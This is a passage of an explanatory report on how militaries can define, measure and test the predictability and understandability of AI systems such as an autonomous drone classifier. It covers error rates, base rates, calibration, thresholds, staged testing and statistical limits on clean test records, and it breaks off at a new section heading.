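# Making military AI predictable and understandable: testing, research and doctrine

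## What it means for a military system to be predictable and understandable

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from recruitment and equipment maintenance to surveillance and targeting. In discussing these uses, governments commonly ask that a system be predictable, meaning that it does what its users expect, and understandable, meaning that it does so for reasons those users can follow. Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023), which compares what states had told UN talks on autonomous weapons, lists both among the points on which states hold much common ground. However, there is still no agreement on what the words mean. In May 2026, over 160 participants joined a UN webinar devoted solely to vocabulary. Richard's *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (2026) reports that the discussion identified predictability,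 reliability and accuracy among the terms that different communities use in different senses.

### Two kinds of system, two kinds of software

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. This definition closely follows one in a 2012 Pentagon directive, quoted by Altmann and Sauer in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. A decision-support system is software that gives people information, forecasts or recommendations but does not itself act. The Israel Defense Forces' use of such systems in Gaza, including to generate targets, drew wide concern. According to Marijan (2025) in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Israel has released little about how these systems work and maintains that it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement.

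An autonomous weapon acts on a surprising output immediately, whereas a decision-support system passes it to a person, who can reject it only if they have time and some independent reason to doubt it. The webinar's panelists warned that a loose notion of accuracy leads people to trust a system too much and then to decide faster, including in targeting.

Suppose a squad sends a small drone into a four-storey apartment building to find out whether armed men occupy it. Flight software steers the drone from room to room, and a second program, the classifier, labels each person on camera as armed or unarmed. In a scouting version, the labels go to the squad leader's tablet, so the classifier serves as decision support even though the drone flies itself. In an armed version, the drone attacks anyone the classifier labels as armed, so the drone and its software together are an autonomous weapon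 system.

A programmer could write the flight software by hand, with rules such as go to the nearest unexplored doorway, keep half a metre from walls, and turn back at 30 per cent battery. Another engineer can read those rules and trace any movement to the line that caused it. Nobody knows how to write such rules for recognizing a rifle in every posture and light, so developers train the classifier instead. They start with a mathematical function that has millions of adjustable numbers, give it labelled pictures, and use a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the function's labels match the correct ones. An engineer can read every number in the finished classifier without finding a rule for recognizing rifles.

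*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) explains why these systems are hard to check. Small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output, there is typically no formal theory to guarantee the behaviour, and testers cannot try every condition. The last problem also applies to large hand-written programs, and a trained classifier with fixed parameters will normally give the same picture the same label every time. But with AI-enabled systems, engineers lose the ability to reason from the inputs they have tried to the ones they have not.

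### Three things to predict

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes between the predictability of a system's performance, its individual actions and its effects.

Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or earlier use. If the classifier labelled 95 of every 100 people correctly in trials and does about as well in the apartment building, its technical predictability is high. A poor classifier that scored 60 in both places would be just as predictable. The 95 percent figure is the classifier's accuracy, which one panelist at the UN webinar pointed out is a model's score on the particular test set its evaluators used. Using that score to forecast performance in the building assumes that the building resembles the test.

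A model that performs well in testing often performs worse in use. One reason is distribution shift, which occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data used to train or test it. A classifier trained on pictures of tidy, well-lit rooms may become much less accurate when the rooms are full of smoke and overturned furniture. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, with AI systems, whose failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. The problem is harder for militaries than for most civilian users because an opponent gains by causing the shift, for example by hanging curtains across a corridor or wrapping rifles in cloth.

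In *Known Unknowns*, a follow-up on data problems, Holland Michel (2021) goes further and argues that autonomous systems will be liable to failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. This is somewhat too sweeping as a guide to practice, because any tester can list conditions such as smoke, darkness and rain, and try them. The phrase "known unknowns" seems right for the conditions that nobody may think to test, such as a full-length mirror at the end of a hallway.

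Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate a system's individual actions on a mission. The drone's actions are hard to anticipate even if nothing goes wrong. The squad does not know where the stairs are, which doors are locked or who is behind them, so it cannot know whether the drone will turn left on the second floor. If the squad did know all this, it could script the flight or skip the search. Militaries buy autonomous systems to cope with situations that users cannot foresee, and this requires some actions that users cannot predict. Unpredictability can also help the squad, because defenders may be able to anticipate a route that the squad can predict exactly.

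Commanders already accept something similar from people. Mission orders state objectives and constraints but leave the method open, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds them well suited to autonomous systems for that reason. It also identifies a tension between the purpose of an autonomous system and the demand for instantaneous human oversight, and proposes easing it by moving much of the control earlier, to when people set mission parameters, risk thresholds and failsafes. The analogy with a human subordinate is limited because software has only the constraints that somebody has encoded, whereas a sergeant ordered to clear a building understands that burning it down is not an option. *Meaningful Human Command* therefore calls for encoding the commander's intent in a form that a machine can act on.

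Some constraints are also more reliable than others. "Stay inside the building" depends on an estimate of position, which engineers can check separately, while "attack only armed people" depends on the classifier and fails whenever the classifier fails. A squad can reasonably accept an unpredictable route from the drone but demand high technical predictability from the component that distinguishes a rifle from a broom.

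Predictability of effects is how well people can foresee the consequences of using a system in a given mission and environment. The squad may correctly expect the armed drone to detonate beside the first armed man in its path, but not know that a family is sheltering behind a plasterboard wall. The same drone, with the same software, would have far more predictable effects in an isolated bunker. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Holland Michel considers a weapon that is supposed to attack only other machines, but may target people anyway if its data about a building are incomplete.

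In the scouting version, the effect of a wrong label depends on whether the squad leader believes it, which is hard to forecast from the classifier's test scores. Decision-support systems built on large language models, which are programs trained on text to generate text, add uncertainty about the advice itself. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the difficulty of anticipating how such models will behave in service, even when they function as designed, but also argues that thorough evaluation can reduce it.

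### Why a reliable system can still surprise its users

Reliability, the traditional measure for machinery, is how often a system performs its task without failure under stated conditions. People easily confuse it with predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes the two on the grounds that a failure can itself be predictable. For example, a drone whose battery always dies after twelve minutes will fail every twenty-minute search, but because the failure is predictable, a squad can plan around it by sending two drones.

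The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose the drone completes 98 of 100 trial searches and flies into a large mirror in the other two. It looks reliable, but if only two of the trial buildings had such mirrors, the results are just as consistent with a drone that would almost certainly crash in any hotel with large mirrors. The success rate does not show this risk. Evaluators could identify it only from a description of the trial buildings and the two failures, and only if somebody had noticed the mirrors.

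*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* partly addresses the problem by proposing that people ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user operates it, rather than whether it is reliable in general. The drone's 98 per cent then applies only to those hundred buildings and to the people who flew the trials, perhaps the manufacturer's own staff. This makes the claim honest but narrow. The webinar's account of predictability is much broader, requiring that users be able to foresee how a weapon will behave in every situation in which they expect to use it. A reliability figure is evidence of such predictability under the test conditions, and the evidence weakens the further a mission departs from them.

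### Understandable to whom

In Holland Michel's scheme, understandability is how well a particular person can grasp what a system does and why, given their training, workload and interface. The engineer who built the classifier may work out, with a week and a full log of the flight, why it labelled a woman with an umbrella as armed, but the squad leader has only a tablet and a few seconds. A military lawyer who reviewed the drone a year earlier needed to know how the classifier performs over thousands of people, rather than why it made one decision.

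So a claim that a system is understandable is incomplete without a statement of who can understand it. Marijan asks whether a commander needs to understand how each node of an AI system connects to the others. The squad leader could probably do little with such knowledge, and would benefit much more from knowing that the classifier confuses long thin objects in poor light.

Several related terms are easy to confuse. The webinar's panelists used transparency for a property of the whole system (what is in it, how its developers built it, how it behaves), traceability for an audit trail back through the data and training, and explainability for the ability to understand why a system produced a specific output. Marijan finds explainability used more broadly in the technical literature, where it covers a general understanding of how a system works and reaches decisions. An explanation method is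 a technique that produces an account of why a model gave a particular output, but that account may not help anyone understand the system better.

A system can be predictable but opaque. After several hundred searches, a squad may know that its drone finds people behind doors and misses people under blankets, even though nobody, including the developers, can say what in its model causes the misses. For many purposes, that is good enough. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) leans towards this view, saying that many existing systems will probably never be transparent and calling for a framework of training and use based on trust. But predictions based on experience are reliable only in the conditions the squad has experienced. A squad that does not know why the drone misses people under blankets cannot tell whether it will also miss people under tarpaulins.

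A system can also be understandable but unpredictable, even without machine learning. Any soldier can fully understand the rule "Go to the nearest unexplored doorway", but it doesn't make the drone's route through an unknown building any more predictable. With trained models, the explanation itself may be only roughly true. One common technique is to fit a simple surrogate, such as a short decision tree, to the opaque model's predictions, and then read the surrogate instead. Marijan notes that the result is an approximation, and that some scholars call what it provides "ersatz understanding". Suppose the surrogate for the drone's classifier amounts to the rule that a person holding a long dark object at chest height is armed. The squad leader can understand this immediately, but if the surrogate and the classifier agree on 95 people in 100, the rule misdescribes the classifier's output for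 the other five. The squad leader can't tell from the rule which people in the next building will be like those five. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* similarly concludes that models with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as models without them.

Explanations also matter for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating, as the law of war requires of attacks, if its outcome cannot be explained. A long test record might show that the drone's classifier separates fighters from civilians well, but it would not settle whether the law also requires a reason in the individual case.

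### Five avenues for action

Holland Michel's study ends with proposals, and *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a brief summary of the study, lists five of them. UNIDIR's press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), addresses the proposals to policy groups, militaries and technical communities together, but some of the three are better placed than others to carry out each one.

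1. *Adopt a common taxonomy and framing.* This is mainly work for states, in UN talks and inside their own defence ministries. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the US defence department could adopt or adapt the draft vocabulary of NIST, the US civilian standards agency, with few exceptions. HCSS's *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding* (2025), from a think tank in The Hague, treats an unambiguous taxonomy as a basic requirement for any effective rule. Panelists at the 2026 webinar were still asking for one, more than five years after the study.

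2. *Explore non-military initiatives.* Researchers can carry most of this, with militaries to judge what transfers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made an early start in June 2018 with a round table of independent experts, and ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) draws on civilian experience to examine the technical side of human control. A method from warehouse robotics will usually arrive with no provision for an opponent who wants the robot to fail.

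3. *Study the factors that determine appropriate levels.* Researchers can measure how smoke or haste changes performance. How much risk is acceptable, and on which missions, is for states to decide.

4. *Develop standardized metrics.* Researchers would design these, using tasks and conditions that militaries supply. Technical predictability is the easiest candidate, since it compares two scores on the same scale. Understandability has no equally obvious unit.

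5. *Assess the viability of training and testing regimes.* Militaries must lead, because they have the ranges and the operators. The wording is cautious: it leaves open the possibility that no affordable regime will give operators a robust understanding of a system or account for its unpredictability.

All five more or less assume that somebody intends to field the system. Several of the webinar's panelists asked whether, before that, AI is the right tool for the task, and wanted states to keep the option of not using it. The study of appropriate levels can also lead to the conclusion that AI should not be used, if a mission requires a higher level than any available system can reach.

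## Setting the required level of predictability and understanding

Testers cannot check whether a drone is "predictable" until somebody says what it must do, in which conditions, and how often it may fail. Setting these requirements takes five steps: describing the task and the harm an error would cause, stating the operating envelope, choosing measures, setting thresholds, and specifying who must understand what about the drone.

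### The task, the harm and the operating envelope

The squad's drone might have to label each person on camera in an occupied building as armed or unarmed, for a squad leader who has ten seconds to look. The classifier can miss an armed person or raise a false alarm by labelling an unarmed person as armed. In the scouting version, a miss may get a soldier shot, while the squad leader has some chance of catching a false alarm. In the armed version, a false alarm may kill a civilian at once, so that version needs a much tighter limit on false alarms, even though the classifier is the same. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) make the same point about software for commanders in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a study by the research organization RAND for the US Air Force. They argue that choosing an accuracy metric requires knowing the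 consequences of a wrong output.

A system's operating envelope is the set of stated conditions (place, weather, targets, opponents, duration) under which there is evidence that it works. The drone's envelope might cover residential buildings of up to six storeys, lit rooms without smoke, rifles carried in the open, and flights of up to twenty minutes. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, asked that every US military AI system have an explicit, well-defined domain of use (quoted by Walsh and colleagues).

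A condition limits use only if the user can check it. A squad leader can see smoke but can't tell whether a building resembles those in the training data, so "buildings similar to the training set" is useless as a limit, even if it's accurate.

Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that performs well in Ukraine and is then used in a desert. She reports that some experts want to restrict systems to the domains they were tested in and require a new approval for any other. But a force that unexpectedly has to fight in the desert would then have to either wait for approval or use the system without evidence that it works there. Opponents can also create conditions the system wasn't tested in, for example by wrapping their rifles in cloth, so each approval needs a review date as well as a list of conditions.

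### Error rates and the meaning of an alert

The most basic measure is the error rate, which testers should calculate separately for each condition in the envelope:

- miss rate in condition c = targets missed in c ÷ all targets in c
- false-alarm rate in condition c = other objects flagged in c ÷ all other objects in c

An overall average can hide the fact that a classifier works in daylight but fails at dusk. Separate rates for each condition reveal such failures, but only in conditions that someone thought to list, and splitting the trials among many conditions leaves few trials in each. These rates also don't show the user how much to trust an alert.

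Suppose the drone's detector finds 95% of armed people and wrongly flags 2% of unarmed people as armed. The squad might use it in a militia outpost, where half the people are armed, or in an inhabited apartment block, where 1% are. The table shows the results if the drone sees 10,000 people in each place.

| | Outpost (half armed) | Apartment block (1% armed) |
|---|---|---|
| Armed people | 5,000 | 100 |
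| Correct alerts | 4,750 | 95 |
| Unarmed people | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False alerts | 100 | 198 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 98% | 32% |

If p is the proportion of targets, then:

share of alerts that are right = 0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

The detector is the same in both places, but in the apartment block about two alerts in three are for an unarmed person. For 98% of alerts in the block to be correct, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.02%. The squad rarely knows p before it enters. A useful requirement therefore sets the lowest proportion of targets at which users may rely on an alert, and includes it in the operating envelope.

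The Patriot air-defence system's record in Iraq in 2003 illustrates this problem. According to the U.S. Army, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed all of them, while coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties. Patriots also hit two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two in eleven. As a share of sorties, the rate was about 0.005%, and a tester with only that figure would have thought the system extremely safe. However, many of those flights probably never came near a battery.

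The rarity of real targets was only part of the cause. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed to both the difficulty of tracking one missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft and known, uncorrected faults in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft.

### Measuring the gap, the confidence and the surprises

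Technical predictability has a simple measure:

gap = error rate in the field − error rate in testing

A gap between test and field error rates can appear even if the classifier performs as it did before in every condition. Suppose it errs on 2% of people in clear rooms and 20% in smoky ones. If a tenth of the test rooms were smoky, its overall error rate in testing was 3.8%. On a mission where half the rooms are smoky, the rate is 11%. Evaluators should therefore compare results from similar conditions before attributing a gap to the software. The measure's main weakness is that it requires knowing the correct labels in the field, and a squad seldom learns whether the people its drone labelled unarmed were unarmed.

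Calibration error measures whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Testers sort people into bands according to the probability that the classifier gave of their being armed, then calculate:

calibration error = Σ (n(b) ÷ N) × |s(b) − a(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of people in band b, N is the total, s(b) is the average stated probability in the band, and a(b) is the share who were actually armed. If the classifier gives 100 people a 90% probability and 70 of them are armed, that band is off by 20 points. With a low calibration error, the squad leader can treat a 60% label differently from a 95% one. But a program that gives everyone the same probability, equal to the overall share of armed people, has no calibration error even though it does not distinguish armed people from unarmed ones. Calibration also depends on the proportion of targets, so a stated 98% that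 is accurate in the outpost would be far too high in the apartment block.

One defence against distribution shift is a component that recognizes unfamiliar inputs and tells the system to stop or ask a person. It needs two figures, since a component that flags everything would catch every unfamiliar input:

- detection rate = unfamiliar inputs flagged ÷ all unfamiliar inputs
- needless-warning rate = familiar inputs flagged ÷ all familiar inputs

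Testers must supply the unfamiliar inputs, so the score covers only surprises that someone imagined. The component also gives no warning when a dangerous input looks familiar. For example, a rifle wrapped in cloth may resemble an ordinary bundle.

For operational predictability, testers can pause a trial at intervals and ask the operator what the system will do next:

forecast rate = correct forecasts ÷ all forecasts

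This needs a baseline. If the drone flies straight on at 80% of the pauses, an operator who always answers "straight on" will score 80% without understanding anything. A fairer measure is skill:

skill = (forecast rate − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

An operator who forecasts 85% of actions correctly then has a skill of only 0.25. This measure still counts failing to forecast a turn the same as failing to forecast an attack. Since the squad can accept an unpredictable route, testers should probably score forecasts separately for the actions that matter, such as attacking or leaving the building. A high score also doesn't show that the actions are good, since an operator may forecast perfectly that the drone will attack anyone holding a broom.

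### Setting the thresholds

A threshold should follow from the harm identified at the start. Let H be the harm of acting on a false alert and M the harm of ignoring a true one. If reducing expected harm is the aim, a user should act only when:

share of alerts that are right > H ÷ (H + M)

If wrongly attacking someone is 19 times as bad as letting an armed person go, at least 95% of alerts must be right. If the only response is to send the drone back for another look, a false alert might do a quarter of the harm of a missed target, and 20% would be enough. An alert that is right 32% of the time can therefore justify a second look, but it falls far short of the 95% needed for an attack. The formula makes the judgement explicit, but people will still disagree about the ratio, and the law of war restricts attacks in ways that no ratio captures. Testers also need enough trials to show that a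 system meets the chosen percentage.

Deciding who should set the threshold is harder. In 2020, UNIDIR found it unclear how anyone could measure or enforce appropriate thresholds. One approach would be a universal threshold, such as a false-alarm rate of no more than 1% for every autonomous weapon that attacks people. States could compare systems against it, and a commander under pressure could not quietly relax it. There is some reason to want a universal threshold, since Marijan expects differences in technical capability to produce uneven testing standards among states and warns that developers can game the self-certification they offer to militaries.

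However, the alert example is a serious problem for any universal limit on error rates. If the detector still finds 95% of targets, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean that about 99% of alerts are right in the outpost but only about 49% in the apartment block. Regulators could instead require a minimum share of alerts to be right, but the share a detector achieves depends on who is in the building, which an inspector cannot know in advance. A universal limit also requires every developer to take the same test, because a developer who chooses the test rooms can meet the limit by picking easy ones. But if developers know which rooms the shared test uses, they can train for them.

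Thresholds set for each use avoid most of these problems but are easier to weaken. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system, and that forces prepare to adapt its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. This makes sense when a staff moves from a quiet sector to a crowded city. But risk tolerance can also change because a unit is losing, and the officer who wants to use the system may then be the one who decides it is good enough.

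Militaries should probably follow the same procedure for every system but set most of the numbers according to the use. Every system would need a written operating envelope, error rates by condition and a stated harm ratio. An authority other than the unit using the system would set a minimum standard for each class of use. Commanders could raise that standard freely but would need recorded approval to lower it. Other states could then check that a military follows the procedure, though they would have to take much of the evidence on trust.

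### Who must understand what, and when

Understandability needs the same treatment, with a task for each person in place of a general demand that the system be clear.

| Person | When | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | During development | Trace a recurring error to the data or component behind it |
| Tester | Before approval | State which conditions the evidence covers and where errors rise |
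| Commander | When planning a mission | Judge whether the mission lies inside the envelope and how far to believe an alert |
| Operator | During the mission, often in seconds | See what the system is doing and recognize when to doubt or stop it |
| Investigator | After an incident | Establish from records whether the system malfunctioned or a person misused it |

Marijan cites the US National Academies' distinction between display transparency, a real-time view of what a system is doing, and explainability, an explanation afterwards of why it did it. Operators mostly need the first and investigators the second. She also cites Nathan Gabriel Wood, who argues that a commander only needs to know when a system will work and when it won't, and quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with being able to trace and monitor the critical parts of a process. Marijan accepts that soldiers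 don't need to be programmers, but points out that assigning responsibility for a possible war crime requires some explanation of what happened.

These abilities can be tested. An examiner can give commanders twenty mission descriptions and count how many they correctly place inside or outside the envelope, or introduce faults in a simulator and count how many faults the operators stop in time. The investigator's requirement has to be set early, because a flight log can't be recovered if the drone never recorded it. Explanation methods may help with some of these tasks, but a requirement should specify the task and leave the method open.

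### Deciding whether AI suits a command task

A classifier's labels are right or wrong, which makes its errors easy to count in a trial. Many tasks in command and control, the work of planning and directing forces, have no answer key. Walsh and colleagues offer a method for deciding whether a particular AI system suits such a task, in five steps:

1. Rate the task from 0 to 4 on ten characteristics, such as its tempo, the scarcity of data and the operational risks.
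2. Rate each candidate system from 0 to 4 on eight capabilities, such as computational efficiency, robustness, explainability and assuredness, which is how well an expert can determine that the system operates as intended.
3. Compare the two sets of ratings.
4. Choose measures of the system's performance, its effect on the mission and its suitability for service.
5. Build the remaining candidates and test them.

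For the comparison, the RAND team asked a panel of AI researchers how important each capability was for each characteristic, and kept the 36 of 80 pairs that the panel rated extremely important. Analysts multiply the two ratings in each pair and add up the products. The study applies this method to software that drafts a master air attack plan, which allocates aircraft to missions. A mixed-integer program, which searches for the best possible plan, scored 176. A greedy heuristic, which builds a plan quickly by taking the best available step each time, scored 199. The heuristic scored 9 points lower on optimality, but 24 points higher on computational efficiency and 8 points higher on explainability.

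These scores help show what a choice depends on but are less useful for making it. In the study's chess example, an older search algorithm scored 85 and AlphaZero, a much stronger player, scored 33, mainly because it rated zero for explainability and assuredness. Adding up products also lets strengths offset a fatal weakness. The mixed-integer program scored 176 despite a zero for computational efficiency, but a staff that needs its plan within the hour might have to reject it regardless of its total. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rest on expert judgement, that all 36 pairs count equally, and that a task's characteristics may change, for instance when a commander loses the initiative.

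The broader findings are more persuasive than the totals. On average, ten command processes had 93% of the characteristics, while ten games and test environments of the kind researchers use to develop AI had 30%. The panel considered robustness extremely important for nine of the ten characteristics and assuredness for seven, but all four learning systems in the sample scored zero for assuredness. None of the systems was a large language model, so the individual ratings are little help in assessing the newest staff tools. The study suggests that if no candidate fits a whole task, AI should be given only the parts that suit it.

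It also found that developers tend to measure the wrong things. The team sorted 241 metrics from 30 funding announcements by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found that they focused heavily on the system's performance and much less on its effect on the mission or its suitability for service. Mission success is not an adequate substitute for measuring the quality of a decision, because luck or a change in the weather can make a bad decision succeed or a good one fail. Walsh and colleagues suggest simulating the same decision under other conditions to see whether it would still work.

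CSET puts less weight on scoring and more on what a system could possibly predict. Its framework covers whether the system's scope is clear, whether the data support its conclusions, and what the person and machine can do as a single system. It separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can use well-tested equations to forecast where a shell will land, but data about combat are scarce, and no amount of data would remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do. A requirement for 95% accuracy makes sense for the shell's landing point, but there may be no honest way to show that a system meets it when predicting the enemy's next move.

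### Judging the team instead of the model

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary published in August, Pfaff (2026) accepts reliability as a standard for classifiers, because people can in principle check a label and retrain the model. Plans are harder to judge by their results, since the best available plan may fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed. For planning, he argues, militaries should judge how well the whole team of people and machines fits its environment.

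He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the team detects and presents the relevant information accurately and intelligibly. Inferential fit is whether it produces plausible explanations that suit the context. Output and adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the team revises its view in response to feedback. Commanders and staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and look for signs that their understanding no longer matches events.

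Pfaff also suggests, following John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching a machine that seldom fails. This is possible, but it depends on how often the model errs and how many of its errors people catch. If a model errs once in 100 cases and its operators catch nothing, one error gets through. If a worse model errs ten times in 100, its operators must catch more than nine of the ten to do better. The argument is a good reason to measure how many errors people catch, but it gives little reason to prefer the worse model.

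Fit is weak as a requirement mainly because Pfaff gives it no unit or pass mark, and much of the assessment takes place once operations have begun, so a procurement official could not use it to reject a system beforehand. Exercises could partly fix this. Examiners could plant errors in the software's advice and count how many the staff catch, compare the same staff's plans with and without the system, or change the enemy's behaviour halfway through and time how long the staff take to notice.

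Pfaff compares trust in such a team to trust in one's own senses, and remarks that predators need only catch enough prey to survive. The analogy works for a staff guessing at enemy intentions, where a wrong guess mainly harms its own side and the next cycle may correct it. It works badly for attacks, because a failed hunt harms the predator itself, while the squad's mistake harms the family behind the plasterboard wall. If a staff plans a strike using the drone's labels, the classifier should still have to meet its own false-alarm limit, however well the team performs as a whole.

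## Planning and running tests before fielding

A limit on false alarms is useful only if testers can show that the drone meets it. To be confident that it meets the 0.02% limit the apartment block would require, they would have to see it assess about 15,000 unarmed people without a single false alarm, and no army will stage that in real buildings. Testers therefore use several kinds of test, ranging from stored pictures, which are cheap and plentiful, to exercises with soldiers, which are slow and expensive but much closer to combat conditions.

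### From stored pictures to field exercises

Armed forces traditionally test in two phases. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specification. In operational testing, typical users try to accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Department of the Air Force, describes how aircraft have gone through these phases in sequence. Aircraft went into service if they passed operational testing and back to the engineers if they failed.

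The study's committee concluded that this sequence fails for AI because a model in service is certain to meet conditions missing from its training data, and developers must keep retraining it. It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI.

That finding is now partly out of date. The Pentagon has since issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which collects methods for developmental testing. Programmes may not follow them, and both documents leave gaps. The guidebook excludes decision-support systems, but their testers can use the separate *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The manual excludes generative AI, such as the language models that advise staffs, and reinforcement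 learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The drone's classifier learned from labelled pictures, and test procedures are most mature for that kind of AI.

Testing the classifier begins with held-out data, pictures its developers did not use for training. The Department of Defense manual divides the pictures into four sets. Developers train the classifier on a training set and choose its settings with a validation set. They share a test set with the testers, so that both score the finished classifier in the same way. The testers also keep an independent set, which shares no pictures with the others and which the developers never see. This set is needed because developers who can see their scores will keep whichever version did best, and some of its advantage will be luck.

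Keeping the same picture out of both the training and test sets is a weak safeguard, because two frames of one video can show the same man in the same corridor. Testers should probably put all the pictures from any one building in the same set.

Testers can use held-out data to measure a classifier's error rates on thousands of people in an afternoon, separately for each condition, and no other stage of testing can realistically include 15,000 unarmed people. But the score depends on which pictures are in the dataset, and a good score doesn't show that the classifier uses sensible cues. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that seems to recognize stop signs but may brake for anything in a certain shade of red. Testers could discover this only with pictures of other red objects.

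In simulation, the drone's software flies through computer-generated buildings. The drone now acts on its labels, so testers might see it mistake a coat stand for a gunman and circle it until the battery runs out. Simulations that run faster than real time can cover trillions of scenarios, according to the Department of Defense. However, some software only works properly at normal speed, which removes much of this advantage. Every result also depends on how well the simulation represents buildings, cameras and people.

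Testers then connect the drone's own hardware to the simulation. Its onboard computer sits on a bench and receives simulated camera pictures at the rate they would arrive in flight. This shows whether the drone makes decisions in time. At two metres a second, a half-second delay carries it a metre closer to the wall. Engineers may also have to compress a classifier to fit a small computer, and the test can reveal whether this has made it perform worse. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers should consider these effects. Soldiers can take part using their tablets. In a more elaborate version, a real drone flies around an empty hall while a computer adds simulated gunmen to its camera feed. These tests still leave out anything nobody has modelled, such as dust on the lens or a radio signal that fades behind concrete.

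In live developmental tests, the complete drone flies through a closed site where the test team controls what it meets. To find out what causes an error, the team can place an actor with a broom in a doorway, then repeat the flight with the lights off. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends recording what a system perceived and how it reached its decision, as well as what it did, because the same mistake could come from a faulty sensor, poor training data or a coding error. The team's control also limits these tests, since the drone only meets surprises that the team prepared.

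In operational tests, an ordinary squad uses the drone in an exercise where the defenders can act freely. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it is meant to perform, and whether users recognize and react to unexpected behaviour. These tests give more direct evidence of operational predictability and understandability than any earlier stage. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on the ethics of developing such weapons, argues that testing should also compare AI with the alternatives, which here means running the same exercise with squads that have no drone. But exercises are few, and even twenty without a serious failure are compatible with a failure rate of about one in seven.

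Testers should go through these stages repeatedly, as the Department of Defense recommends, first with single components, such as the classifier and its camera, and later with the whole system. Large batches of simulated trials show where the drone nearly always succeeds, where it nearly always fails, and where the result is uncertain. Testers then use their live trials on the uncertain cases, from which they learn most. If the live and simulated results differ, they look for the flaw in the simulation, correct it and run the batch again.

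### What a clean record proves

Suppose the drone has the same unknown probability p of failing on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

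After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the drone's failure rate is 0.99%. If the drone failed more often than that, testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The true rate may be much lower, but testers can't establish that from these trials. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Those 300 trials provide weaker evidence about each set of conditions in the operating envelope. Five conditions with two states each make 32 combinations: daylight or darkness, clear air or smoke, a bare or a cluttered room, a rifle in the open or partly hidden, and one person or several. Testers could run nine trials of each combination, with twelve left over. If all nine succeed, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate for that combination is below about 28%. (With so few trials, the 3 ÷ n rule overestimates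 the limit, at 33%.) If testers want to be 95% confident in all 32 limits at once, each limit rises to about 51%.

The width of these limits matters because a drone can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often in one combination. If missions were spread evenly over the 32 combinations, a drone that failed 32% of the time in one and never in the other 31 would have an overall failure rate of 1%.

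Bringing every combination down to 1% would take about 9,600 clean trials. The National Academies reported in 2023 that the Air Force's 412th Test Wing flew just over 1,900 test missions a year. At that rate, the trials would take the whole wing about five years if each one were an aircraft sortie. Thirty-two combinations is also a very small number, since thirty conditions with two states each give more than a billion. The Department of Defense guidebook puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios for an autonomous system in the billions to trillions.

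The formula also doesn't hold if the trials aren't independent. If testers film 30 actors ten times each, they have 300 results, but the classifier may treat each actor in much the same way every time. The 300 results could then provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would bound the failure rate at about 9.5%.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A drone that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its developers get ten attempts, each with 300 new trials, the chance that at least one attempt has no failures rises to about 40%, even if their repairs between attempts achieved nothing. An official who sees only the successful attempt will be badly misled, so test reports should list every attempt.

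### Getting more out of each trial

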